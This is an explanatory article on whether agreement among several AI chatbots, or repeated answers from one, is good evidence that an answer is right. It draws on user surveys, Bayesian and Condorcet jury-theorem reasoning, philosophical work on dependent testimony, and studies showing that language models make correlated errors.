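# Agreement among AI chatbots as evidence of truth

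## What it means to check a chatbot by agreement

An AI chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Its answers are often right, but the wrong ones can read just as smoothly. A person who does not know enough to tell them apart can ask the same chatbot again, or ask a different one, and see whether the answers match. Checking by agreement means treating a match as a reason to believe the answer and a mismatch as a reason to doubt it.

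Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about the usual oral dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. One version gives the correct starting dose of 100 mg twice a day. The other gives 500 mg twice a day, and its usual maintenance dose is also five times too high. Both versions include a note that doses vary with the patient's response and end with advice to consult a healthcare professional. Other participants saw a right or a wrong answer about plant care or school physics. Across all 5,151 people and all three topics, the right answers got an average accuracy rating of 3.78 out of 5 and the wrong ones 3.63. The difference is statistically significant but far too small to protect a patient from a wrong dose.

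People often ask chatbots questions like this. According to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one health reason. A quarter use them to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor.

### Four checks

Someone who has the labetalol answer on screen, and no pharmacist to ask, can check it in four ways.

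- Ask the same chatbot again, by pressing "regenerate" or by opening a new conversation. Drawing several answers to one question from one model is resampling.
- Ask several chatbots separately, giving each the same question and showing none of them the others' answers. A set of answers to one question, from several models or from repeated runs of one, is a panel.
- Have a second chatbot check the first one's answer. The user pastes in the text that recommends 500 mg and asks whether it is right.
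- Look for disagreement. A panel whose members give more than one answer is a split. The usual starting dose cannot be both 100 mg and 500 mg, so a split between those figures means that at least one answer is wrong, though it leaves open which.

A chatbot given only the question has to produce a dose itself, but if it is asked to judge somebody else's answer, the dose in that answer influences its verdict. Asking "are you sure?" in the same conversation has the same drawback, because the chatbot's earlier answer is still part of the text it works from. A new conversation usually avoids this, unless the product carries over a memory of old ones.

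### Where an answer comes from

The model is the trained system that produces text. The chatbot is the product built on it, and the company may add web search, memory and hidden instructions to that product.

Developers first train a language model to predict text. A training program takes a passage from a very large collection of web pages, books and other writing, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the token that came next in the passage slightly more probable. After many repetitions, developers train the model further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it responds to questions instead of just continuing them.

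A trained chatbot contains no file of facts to look up. The same process produces its true and false statements, and anything that recurs in the training text affects its parameters, whether it is a fact or a mistake. Yet when Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) surveyed 63 senior computer engineering students for *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, many described a kind of search engine that makes something up when its "database" has no answer.

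To write an answer, the software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats, so the same question can get different answers. As an invented example, suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to 100 mg, 0.2 to 200 mg and 0.1 to 500 mg at the point where the starting dose belongs. Three separate runs will all give the same dose about 35% of the time, since 0.7³ + 0.2³ + 0.1³ = 0.352.

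Developers can make the likeliest answers more or less likely to be drawn with a setting called temperature, written T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5 the three probabilities become roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and three runs now agree about 75% of the time. The model itself has not changed, and the runs would agree just as often if the 0.7 had belonged to the wrong dose. Many chatbots don't show users this setting, so a user who counts matching answers can't tell how much of the agreement comes from it.

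Retrieval lets a chatbot draw on web pages as well as its training data. When the user asks a question, the chatbot searches the web and copies text from the pages it finds into the model's input before the model writes its answer. The chatbot can therefore use information newer than its training data and link to its sources. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) describes Microsoft's Copilot doing this with Bing search results. Many participants in that study believed that Copilot ran a web search and summarised the results, and then used the same search engines to verify its answers. If the search returns the page that Copilot used, the user is checking the answer against its own source.

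Two products with different names may also use the same or related models. Developers release several models that share data and methods, companies license models from one another, and some developers publish a model's parameters so that others can adapt it. Models from one developer, or derived from one base model, form a model family. For example, Microsoft offers both OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models in Copilot's Researcher tool, so a user who asks ChatGPT and then turns to Copilot for a second opinion may be consulting OpenAI's models both times. Source dependence means that two sources agree partly because of a common origin or influence, and not only because each tracks the truth.

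### The novice's problem

The philosopher Alvin Goldman described the general problem in his 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* He imagined a novice listening to two people who both claim expertise and contradict each other. Much of what they say is "esoteric", meaning that only someone with the expertise can judge whether it is true. The novice cannot settle the disagreement by examining the claims, so Goldman asked what else could justify trusting one speaker over the other.

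He considered five kinds of evidence. The novice can watch the two experts argue, and may notice that one has a reply to every objection while the other does not. The novice can count how many other experts take each side. It may also help to know the speakers' credentials and standing among other experts, and their interests and biases. The last kind is the speakers' track records, which a novice can use because some claims that only experts can judge at first can later be checked by anyone. For example, working out when an eclipse will occur takes astronomical knowledge, but anyone in the right place can see whether it does.

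Most of this evidence is hard for a chatbot user to get, or hard to use. A language model can produce a fluent argument for 500 mg as easily as for 100 mg. Credentials don't help much either. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, point out that clients don't need to judge a lawyer's advice for themselves because lawyers are licensed and have ethical duties, while chatbots have nothing comparable. Published test scores give some record of past performance, but they average over questions that may be nothing like the user's. Agreement is much easier to check, because getting a second answer takes a minute and requires no expertise.

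Owens and colleagues reach a similar view from their study of people who use chatbots for legal problems. These users consult a chatbot because they lack legal expertise, so they cannot tell whether its advice is legally correct. They can still judge whether it reads like a lawyer's letter, whether it is specific and reassuring, and whether several models give the same advice.

The parallel with Goldman's novice is inexact because the novice starts with experts who disagree and has to choose between them, while a chatbot user normally starts with one answer and has to seek a second opinion. Goldman also doubted that greater numbers alone add weight when the experts depend on one another, though philosophers still dispute this.

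### How often people check this way

People use agreement as a cue without being prompted. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants answered questions with a chatbot as their first source and web search as another, then explained in their own words how they had decided what to trust. Agreement between multiple sources was the most common theme. Of the 199 participants whose explanations the study sorted into groups, 33 always checked, 115 checked under certain conditions and 51 did not mention checking. However, participants mostly meant agreement between the chatbot and the web, and many trusted the search results over the chatbot when the two conflicted.

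In May 2025, Warren and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults who used a chatbot at least once a month how often they took each of seven steps to verify an answer. Comparing responses from several chatbots was one of the two least common steps, along with asking the chatbot how confident it was. The most common were looking up more information online, reviewing the sources the chatbot gave and checking what other people had written online. Only 39 of the 1,000 never verified anything, and only 14 always did.

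Owens and colleagues collected 153 first-person accounts, posted on Reddit between January 2023 and January 2026, of people using AI for their own legal matters. Fifteen accounts (9.8%) described putting a question to several models, and one writer spoke of making the models "argue with each other" to expose errors and omissions. About 17% reported an independent check of any kind, whether by comparing models, consulting legal sources or asking professionals. Comparing models was therefore rare, but more than half of the accounts that mention an independent check appear to include it. The 9.8% and 17% figures are lower bounds on what people did, since a writer may have checked an answer without saying so. The sample also includes only people who chose to post about AI and law, so it is a poor guide to chatbot users in general.

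Re-asking the same chatbot seems to be more common, though the evidence is weak. BetaNews' *Americans increasingly verify AI chatbot answers using Google or other sources* reports a survey by ChatOn, which sells a chatbot, in which 48% of respondents asked follow-up questions to check answers and 39% looked the information up elsewhere. The article gives no sample size, and asking a follow-up question is only loosely similar to asking the original question again. The survey also found that 42% rephrased their prompts, but they did so to get better results, not to check answers.

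In Shoufan and Esmaeil's survey, 70% of students' comments about verifying answers concerned outside sources such as lecture slides and textbooks. The other 30% concerned going back to the same model to ask again, request a source or ask how confident it was. One student took changing answers to the same question as a sign that "the model is guessing rather than recalling accurate knowledge."

Many users don't regularly check chatbot answers. In an April survey by the security company F-Secure (2026), 29.9% of users said they checked regularly, 34.6% only sometimes and 35.5% rarely or never, although nearly nine in ten considered checking to be fully or mostly their own responsibility. These results look worse than those of Warren and colleagues, but F-Secure groups people who rarely check with those who never do, while Warren and colleagues count them as verifying some of the time.

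Many people have the means to compare chatbots' answers. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and its chart *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) shows that 44% ever use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot and 14% Meta AI, with smaller shares for the rest. Including those smaller shares, the figures add up to 116%, so some people must use more than one.

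In March, Ipsos (2026) polled 2,021 adults for the research organisation Epoch AI, asking only about the past week. Half had used an AI service, and the shares for each service imply that these people had used about 1.7 services each on average. However, using several services does not necessarily involve comparing their answers. Nearly half of the Gemini users had encountered it as a summary at the top of a Google search, and a person who reads such a summary and later drafts a letter with ChatGPT has not compared the two. Inflection AI's *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* (2026), which relied on paid respondents, also found that many people used several chatbots, and for different reasons.

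### Products that compare models for the user

Tedium is part of the obstacle. *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025) describes user interface designers who entered identical prompts into several AI tools and compared the results by hand. The study calls this cumbersome and repetitive, and proposes a "compare" function that would send one prompt to several models at once. Companies now sell similar products.

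Microsoft's version, Model Council, is a mode of Researcher, the part of Copilot that writes research reports. It runs one question through a GPT model and a Claude model at the same time and keeps both full reports. It adds a summary of where the two reports agree, where they differ and what only one of them contributes. Microsoft tells users that they can choose one report, or combine the two, "with higher confidence". Users need a Copilot licence and membership of Microsoft's early-access programme, and their company's administrator must first allow Anthropic's models.

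Perplexity, whose chatbot is built around web search, has a mode with the same name but a different design. According to the technology news outlet CIOL, it sends a query to three models, for example one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A fourth model, the synthesiser, combines their responses into a single answer, resolving conflicts where it can and marking where the models agreed and where they differed. CIOL presents those marks as signals of confidence, uncertainty and possible blind spots. Users of Microsoft's product can read both reports in full and judge whether they agree, whereas Perplexity's users read a merged answer in which a model has already made that judgement.

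*The Star Chamber*, a tool described on the blog of the company Mozilla.ai, is a counterpart for software developers. It sends code to models from several providers for review and sorts their comments by consensus, so the developer can see which problems several models raised and which only one did. According to the blog, the tool is useful because every model has blind spots, and a developer who uses only one model gets a single perspective on decisions with long-term consequences.

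## How much agreement is worth when sources are not independent

Perplexity's Model Council and similar products mark where several models agree, and people who compare chatbots by hand look for the same thing. How much agreement should raise their confidence depends on how often the sources are right and how likely they are to agree when an answer is wrong. Users seldom know the second probability, and a small change in it can greatly change how much agreement is worth.

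### Agreement between independent sources

A user who has no idea whether 100 mg twice a day is the usual starting dose of labetalol puts the odds at even, or 1 to 1. Suppose a chatbot that is right 80% of the time on such yes/no questions says yes. The chance of hearing "yes" was 0.8 if the true answer is yes and 0.2 if it is no. Dividing the first number by the second gives the likelihood ratio, 4. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds by that ratio, so they become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

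Two more chatbots, also right 80% of the time, answer yes as well. If all three are independent, each answer multiplies the odds by 4, so the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the general formula. When K independent sources agree, each right with probability p and wrong with probability q, their answer is right with probability 1/(1 + (q/p)^K).

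If the other two chatbots only repeat the first, then once it says yes, they will say yes whether the true answer is yes or no. The likelihood ratio for each of them is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. The probability that the true answer is yes is still 80%, the same as with the first chatbot alone.

The same reasoning applies to sources that are only partly independent. Each additional matching answer multiplies the odds by the chance of it matching the earlier ones if they were right, divided by the chance of it matching them if they were wrong. In this example, that ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, for an independent source and 1/1, or 1, for a copy.

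Two sources are independent, in the sense used here, if one source's answer doesn't help predict the other's once the true answer is known. Independent sources can still agree often because both are often right. Two independent chatbots that are each 80% accurate will give the same answer to 68% of yes/no questions (0.8² + 0.2²), so frequent agreement doesn't prove dependence.

The starting odds matter too. If a user has good reason to put the odds at 10 to 1 against a claim, endorsement by three independent chatbots raises its probability to 86%, while endorsement by three copies of one chatbot raises it to only 29%.

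### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet analyzed majority votes on questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. His jury theorem assumes that each voter is right more often than chance and that the votes are independent. Under those conditions, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty. Textbook versions usually give every voter the same accuracy, but as Sasahara and colleagues note, the theorem doesn't need that.

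If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time in a panel of three, 94.2% in a panel of five and 98.0% in a panel of nine. The figure for three is lower than the 98.5% above because it includes panels in which one member dissents. For someone who has just seen three chatbots agree, the relevant figure is unanimity accuracy, which is how often an answer is right when every member of the panel gives it.

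Competence matters because, by the same theorem, a majority is less accurate than its individual members when each is right less than half the time. If each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time, and larger groups do worse still. A chatbot with a high average score can easily fall below 50% on some kinds of questions, such as those that involve a widespread misconception.

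Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. Suppose that the whole panel copies one member on half of all questions and everyone answers independently on the other half. Each member is still right 80% of the time, but a majority of three is now right 84.8% of the time, and no panel can do better than 90%, because on half of the questions it is only as good as the member it copies. The political economist Krishna Ladha extended the theorem to correlated votes in 1992 and showed that a majority can still do better than its average member if the average correlation between votes is low enough.

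*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compares a real panel with Condorcet's ideal, in which members err independently. Nine language models from seven model families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A verdict counted as right if it matched the most common verdict of 100 human annotators. In a simulation in which the models kept their individual error rates but erred independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. The real majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. On another set of sentence pairs, the best model was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%.

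Kohli also tried standard methods of combining the votes, including giving more weight to the more accurate models. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one. However, a third of the items came from those on which the human annotators disagreed most, so some of the models' shared "errors" are probably defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

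### The effective number of votes

Error correlation is the degree to which models are wrong on the same questions, beyond what their separate accuracies predict. It is 0 if one model's errors give no clue to another's, and 1 if the two models fail on exactly the same questions. With k answers and an average correlation of r between each pair, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

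The survey statistician Leslie Kish developed this formula for samples whose members resemble one another. Interviewing five people from one household gives a pollster less information than interviewing five strangers. In Kohli's panel the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes.

As the number of models k grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. At Kohli's correlation, that limit is 2.6 votes, however many models are on the panel. Five of the nine models together supply an average of 1.96 effective votes, and adding the other four raises the total by only 0.22.

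The formula gives the exact loss of precision from averaging correlated measurements. It only approximates what happens when answers agree, because it depends on how often models fail together, not on whether they give the same wrong answer when they do.

### When wrong answers coincide

The model in *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) has three inputs: the average accuracy *a* of the panel's members, the correlation *r* between their errors, and the chance *s* that a member that gets the question wrong picks the popular wrong answer.

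Each question has a probability p that any one model will answer it correctly. Across questions, p follows a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, with mean a and a spread that depends on c = 1/r − 1. If r is close to 0, c is large and p is nearly the same for every question. If r is close to 1, c is small and most questions are either very easy or very hard, so the models tend to be right or wrong together. Given p, the models answer independently. Each model that answers incorrectly gives the popular wrong answer with probability s, and otherwise gives a wrong answer that no other model gives.

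The shared-error floor is the share of questions on which the whole panel gives the same wrong answer. No measure of agreement can detect these errors, because the panel looks exactly as it does when everyone is right. For a panel of k models Liu derives

floor = s^k × the product of ((1 − a)c + j) / (c + j), for j = 0, 1, …, k − 1.

The product is the probability that all k models are wrong, and s^k is the probability that, in that case, they all choose the popular wrong answer. Replacing 1 − a with a in the product gives the probability that all k are right. Unanimity accuracy is this probability divided by the sum of itself and the floor.

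For three models that are each right 80% of the time, with r = 0.47, c is 1.13. The chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.894 × 0.928 = 0.664, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.576 × 0.712 = 0.082. On a yes/no question there is only one wrong answer to give, so s = 1 and the floor is 8.2%. When the three agree, they are right in 0.664/(0.664 + 0.082), or 89%, of cases. Other inputs give these results:

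| Error correlation (r) | Chance of the popular wrong answer (s) | All three right | All three give the same wrong answer | Right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 51.2% | 0.8% | 98.5% |
| 0.47 | 1 | 66.4% | 8.2% | 89.0% |
| 0.68 | 1 | 72.0% | 12.6% | 85.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.47 | 0.5 | 66.4% | 1.0% | 98.5% |
| 0.68 | 0.5 | 72.0% | 1.6% | 97.9% |

The correlations are Liu's averages, 0.47 for models from different families and 0.68 for repeated samples of one model. The 80% and the values of s are illustrative.

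Correlated errors make agreement more common and less informative. Three independent models with 80% accuracy all agree on 52% of yes/no questions, while three equally accurate models whose errors have a correlation of 0.68 all agree on 85%. A user who judges a panel by how often its models agree would prefer the correlated panel, even though its agreement is weaker evidence.

At r = 0.47, lowering s from 1 to 0.5 brings unanimity accuracy back to 98.5%, the figure for three independent sources on a yes/no question. The models still fail together just as often, but when all three fail, they all give the popular wrong answer only one time in eight. Otherwise their answers differ, and the user sees a split. Agreement on an exact number or a name, where there are many ways to be wrong, can therefore be much stronger evidence than agreement on yes or no. This advantage disappears if most models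 pick the same wrong answer.

In Kohli's counts, all nine models were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on less than one item. The models were unanimous on 319 items, so they all gave the same wrong label on 29 of the 51. On the other 22, they split between the two wrong labels, and that disagreement would have warned anyone comparing their answers. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99% for independent judges.

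For three models on a yes/no question, the Kish formula comes close to Liu's result. At r = 0.47, three answers count as 1.55 independent votes. Multiplying the odds by 4 to the power 1.55 gives a probability of 89.5%, compared with 89.0% in the table. At r = 0.68, both methods give about 85%. But the Kish formula ignores s, so the probability it gives is much too low when wrong answers differ from one another.

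Liu tested the model on seven sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. He based the predictions on each set's measured accuracy, correlation and pattern of wrong answers, without adjusting anything afterwards to fit the panel's behaviour. The predictions were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the accuracy of the panel's most common answer and 0.9 points for the shared-error floor. The fit was worst on two sets of 30 hard competition problems each. On one, the predicted accuracy was 53% and the actual accuracy was 43%.

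A single value of s fails when several wrong answers are popular at once. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the simple formula predicted a floor of 41%, but the observed floor was 14%. Liu instead measures the share of wrong answers that goes to each leading wrong option (s₁, s₂ and so on) and replaces s^k with s₁^k + s₂^k + …, which lowers the prediction to 15.5%.

To use these formulas, someone has to measure a, r and s on questions with known answers. Liu estimates that a few hundred questions are enough. That is practical for a company testing a panel for one repeated task, but not for a person with one question about labetalol, and the published averages may not fit that question. The formulas are still useful for showing how widely the value of agreement varies under different assumptions.

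### When more agreement means less

Extra agreement can lower the probability that the answer is right, although in all the examples so far it has raised that probability or left it unchanged.

Suppose that 10% of questions lead every model to the same wrong answer, perhaps because a popular myth appears throughout the training data. On the remaining questions, each model is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. A single model is then right 81% of the time overall (0.9 × 0.9). When two or three models all agree, their answer is right 87% of the time. This falls to 84% when all five of five models agree and 76% when all ten of ten agree, which is lower than the 81% for a single model.

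Unanimous answers become less reliable as the panel grows because larger panels agree less often on ordinary questions. If ten models are each right 90% of the time on these questions and err independently, all ten will be right only 35% of the time. Trap questions, where every model gives the same wrong answer, always produce unanimity. Their share of unanimous answers therefore rises from about 12% with two models to 24% with ten. Adding models does not make a given answer false, but agreement among many models is a sign that the question may be a trap.

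The models in this example have an average accuracy of 81% and an error correlation of 0.47, almost exactly the inputs of Liu's model in the 89% case. The two sets of assumptions nevertheless lead in opposite directions:

| Number of models, all agreeing | Independent, each right 80% of the time | Liu's model (a = 0.8, r = 0.47, s = 1) | One question in ten a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 81% |
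| 2 | 94% | 86% | 87% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 89% | 87% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 92% | 84% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 95% | 76% |

The choice between the last two columns hardly matters for two or three models, but it matters a great deal for ten. Neither the average accuracy nor the correlation shows which column applies. Relying on a large unanimous panel also requires knowing how the models behave on the questions they tend to get wrong.

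Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues analysed this effect, often called the paradox of unanimity, in *Too good to be true* (2016). Their simplest example is a Roman pot dug up in Britain, which is equally likely to be British or Italian. A laboratory test for a trace element gives the right origin 70% of the time, with a positive result indicating Britain. However, 1% of pots come from makers who added the element on purpose, and those test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. The probability of British origin peaks at about 95% after five positive results, then falls to 62% after twenty and continues towards 50%. An uncontaminated British pot would almost certainly have tested negative at least once in twenty tests, so contamination becomes the more likely explanation.

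The same calculation applies to police line-ups. Gunn and colleagues took error rates from experiments with eyewitnesses: a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They added a small chance that the line-up is biased, for example because the suspect stands out from the others. In a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, regardless of guilt. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the odds of guilt start out even, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. If only one in 10,000 is biased, the probability still peaks at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

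Gunn and colleagues connect the result with a rule of ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges, acquitted any defendant whom all the judges found guilty. According to the Talmud, this was because the court had to postpone sentence until the next day in the hope of finding points in the defendant's favour. Gunn and colleagues argue that the rule also makes statistical sense, because in their line-up model guilt would be only slightly more likely than not after 23 unanimous identifications.

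A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, questions the line-up result as described in a news article and suggests it may have relied on an assumption of independence. The suspicion is fair, because the line-up model assumes that bias affects either every witness or none, and that a biased witness's choice does not depend on who committed the crime. Gunn and colleagues use the pot example to show that if the test still has some power after contamination, confidence falls for a while and then climbs back towards certainty, because a very long run of results makes even a poor test informative.

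The trap example depends on a similar assumption, that models agree more reliably when a question fools them than when it doesn't. If each model fell for a trap only 80% of the time, independently of the others, ten agreeing models would be right about 97% of the time, because all ten would rarely fall for the same trap.

### Does a dependent believer add anything?

Philosophers have argued about the same problem with people in place of models. Goldman asked whether a novice should side with the larger group of experts, and gave two examples in which additional people who agree add no evidence. In one, a guru's followers adopt all his opinions. In the other, a listener hears a rumour from four people who all heard it from the same source. The guru's followers are exactly as accurate as he is, since they believe the same things, but a follower's opinion gives no further reason to accept the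 guru's.

Goldman's formal argument uses the likelihood ratio. When one expert, X, believes a claim, agreement from a second expert, Y, adds evidence only if Y is more likely to share the belief when it is true than when it is false. A blind follower always shares X's belief, so the ratio of those two probabilities is 1 and the agreement adds nothing. Goldman points out that the same is true if Y goes along with X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as Y does so equally often whether X is right or wrong. He calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. The philosopher Alexandra (2014) describes the listener's mistake, generally called correlation neglect, as counting the same evidence twice. In her example, Bob repeats to Charles what Andrew told him, and Charles, who has already heard it from Andrew, treats Bob's report as another reason to believe it.

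Goldman's test also explains the trap example. Once two models have agreed, a third gives the same answer with probability 0.90 if they are right and 0.93 if they are wrong. The ratio is slightly below 1, so the third model's agreement is slight evidence against the answer.

Goldman accepts that Y's agreement with X adds evidence if Y might have avoided X's error, and he describes two ways this can happen. Y may reach the belief without going through X, as when two people witness the same event from different places. Or Y may hear X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and agree only after answering them. A novice who has reason to think that experts work in one of these ways can give some weight to how many of them agree. Even then, a small group of reliable and independent experts can outweigh a larger group.

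Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects what he calls Goldman's non-independence principle. He agrees that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but argues that the principle is not true in general, that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that the guru and rumour examples are unconvincing. He ends with a qualified defence of going by the numbers.

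Coady does find an important truth behind the principle, and he explains it using the economics of information cascades. In a cascade, people choose one after another, and each can see what the earlier people chose. Once the first few have made the same choice, the next person can reasonably follow them even if her own information favors a different choice. Everyone after her reasons the same way, so the later choices don't reflect people's private information. The agreement of a thousand people may then reflect only what the first two or three knew, even though nobody was foolish or slavish.

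Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* sets out her argument with a logic exam. Anna, Beth and Chad are equally good at logic. Anna gives one answer, Beth gives the opposite one, and Chad copies Beth. Lackey argues that whether Chad's vote counts depends on how he copied. If he looked over Beth's work before accepting it, her answer has passed a check that Anna's has not. If he only satisfied himself that Beth is generally reliable, his copying is still some evidence that she is. And if he copied without thinking, he was being irrational, so he was never Beth's equal and his opinion would have little weight anyway. In her view, we don't need a special principle about dependence to explain why his vote doesn't count in that last case.

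Barnett replies that a blind copier reasons worse than Beth but is still her equal in accuracy, which is what someone who wants the right answer cares about. He also describes a case in which everybody is rational. Millions of people judge the sex of chickens by how the birds strut, and one person judges by how the birds move their heads. Each method is right 90% of the time. Nobody copies anyone, and nobody ever misapplies a method. If the millions say "male" and the one person says "female", each answer is equally likely to be right, because the millions have all used the same fallible method. Two models could likewise be dependent without any contact or copying if their training gave them the same rule of thumb.

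Barnett proposes a test based on prediction rather than copying. If, before either person answered, an observer could have been certain what the second would say given the first's answer, the second answer adds no evidence. If the second answer is only partly predictable, it adds evidence only if the remaining uncertainty is related to the truth. In Barnett's example, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Chad sometimes disagrees with Beth, and if she is reliable he is right more often than not, but someone who already knows her answer learns only about the die roll from his.

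Lackey, Goldman and Barnett agree that a copier who looks for mistakes adds evidence. Lackey still calls him dependent, while Goldman and Barnett call him partly independent because he adds evidence. Suppose that a first source is right 80% of the time, and that a checker always accepts a right answer and catches half of the wrong ones. The checker is twice as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one, so his approval raises the odds that the answer is right from 4:1 to 8:1, or 89%. If he never caught errors, his approval would leave the figure at 80%. If he caught 90% of them, it would raise the figure to 98%, more than the 94% that agreement from a second independent source with 80% accuracy would give. The value of his approval therefore depends on how likely he is to object to a wrong answer, and reading the first answer may make him more or less likely to do so than starting afresh.

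Lackey and Barnett disagree about the copier who vets only his source. Lackey treats Chad's agreement as evidence in such a case. Barnett separates the agreement from the vetting. If an observer doesn't know whether Chad found Beth reliable, seeing him copy her shows that he did, which is some evidence. If the observer already knows, the copying adds nothing. Barnett's distinction seems right, and it suggests that a guru's following could sometimes count as evidence too. If people chose the guru with care, their choice is some evidence that he is reliable, but their later agreement with each of his opinions adds nothing to it.

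Agreement between sources that are not independent can also be stronger evidence than agreement between independent ones. Barnett imagines two students who are each right five times in six. If they are independent, they are right 25 times in 26, or 96% of the time, when they agree. But if each is strong where the other is weak, they will rarely make a mistake on the same question, and their agreement is stronger evidence. If they never err together, it is conclusive.

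## Why different chatbots make the same mistakes

A user who asks a second chatbot hopes the two chatbots will be like Barnett's two students, who are strong in different areas and rarely get the same question wrong. Engineers in the 1980s had a similar hope for N-version programming, in which several people separately write a program from the same specification and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The method needs the versions to fail on different inputs.

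John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two US universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version was very reliable over a million test cases, but two or more failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight, Leveson and Susan Brilliant later traced the faults. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes in logic, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same unusual inputs. So programs can fail together even when no one has copied, because some parts of a problem are harder than others. Language models share these difficulties and much else, including much of their training.

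### How often models share a wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues looked for shared errors in data from two leaderboards, which test many models on the same questions. One, run by the company Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. The other, Stanford's Helm, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

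The wrong answers matched 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% of the time on Helm. Random choice among the wrong options would give 13% and 33%. Every pair of models on Hugging Face exceeded the chance rate, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

In a third test, 20 models rated 1,800 pairs of résumés and jobs on a scale from 1 to 10 for how well the résumé suited the job. Kim and colleagues rated 450 of these pairs by hand and measured how far each model's rating was from the human one. For a typical pair of models from different companies, these gaps had a correlation of about 0.65.

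They then used regression, which estimates how agreement varies with one feature of a pair of models while holding the others constant. The last row of this table is the sum of their estimates for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

| | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Same answer when both are wrong | Same answer when both are wrong | Correlation of gaps from human ratings |
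| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | Not measured | Not measured |
| Both models more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.6 points | +0.09 |

Architecture means the basic design of the network, which models adapted from the same base model usually share. By the regression's estimate, two Hugging Face models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures would still give the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. That is three times the chance rate, so avoiding related models removes only part of the problem. Goel and colleagues, working at the same time with a different measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

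Some pairs of models gave almost identical wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. A user who checked one model's answer against the other's would have had no way to know that the second answer added almost no evidence.

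*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) had earlier found much the same pattern among 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of questions that the Hugging Face leaderboard also uses. Even for the least similar pair of models, the number of matching wrong answers was about three standard deviations above what random choice would produce. For the median pair, it was about 13 above. All 37 models missed the same 160 questions. On one of those, they all gave the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 of them did.

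### Newer models

These models are now old. The newest ones in the résumé test included GPT-4o mini and an October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet. Studies from 2026 find that newer models also share errors, but those studies use different questions and measures, so they don't show whether the problem is growing.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions, with five answers per model to each question. They compared every answer from one model with every answer from another. Among the comparisons in which at least one answer was wrong, they counted the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer. Their score is

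(observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share).

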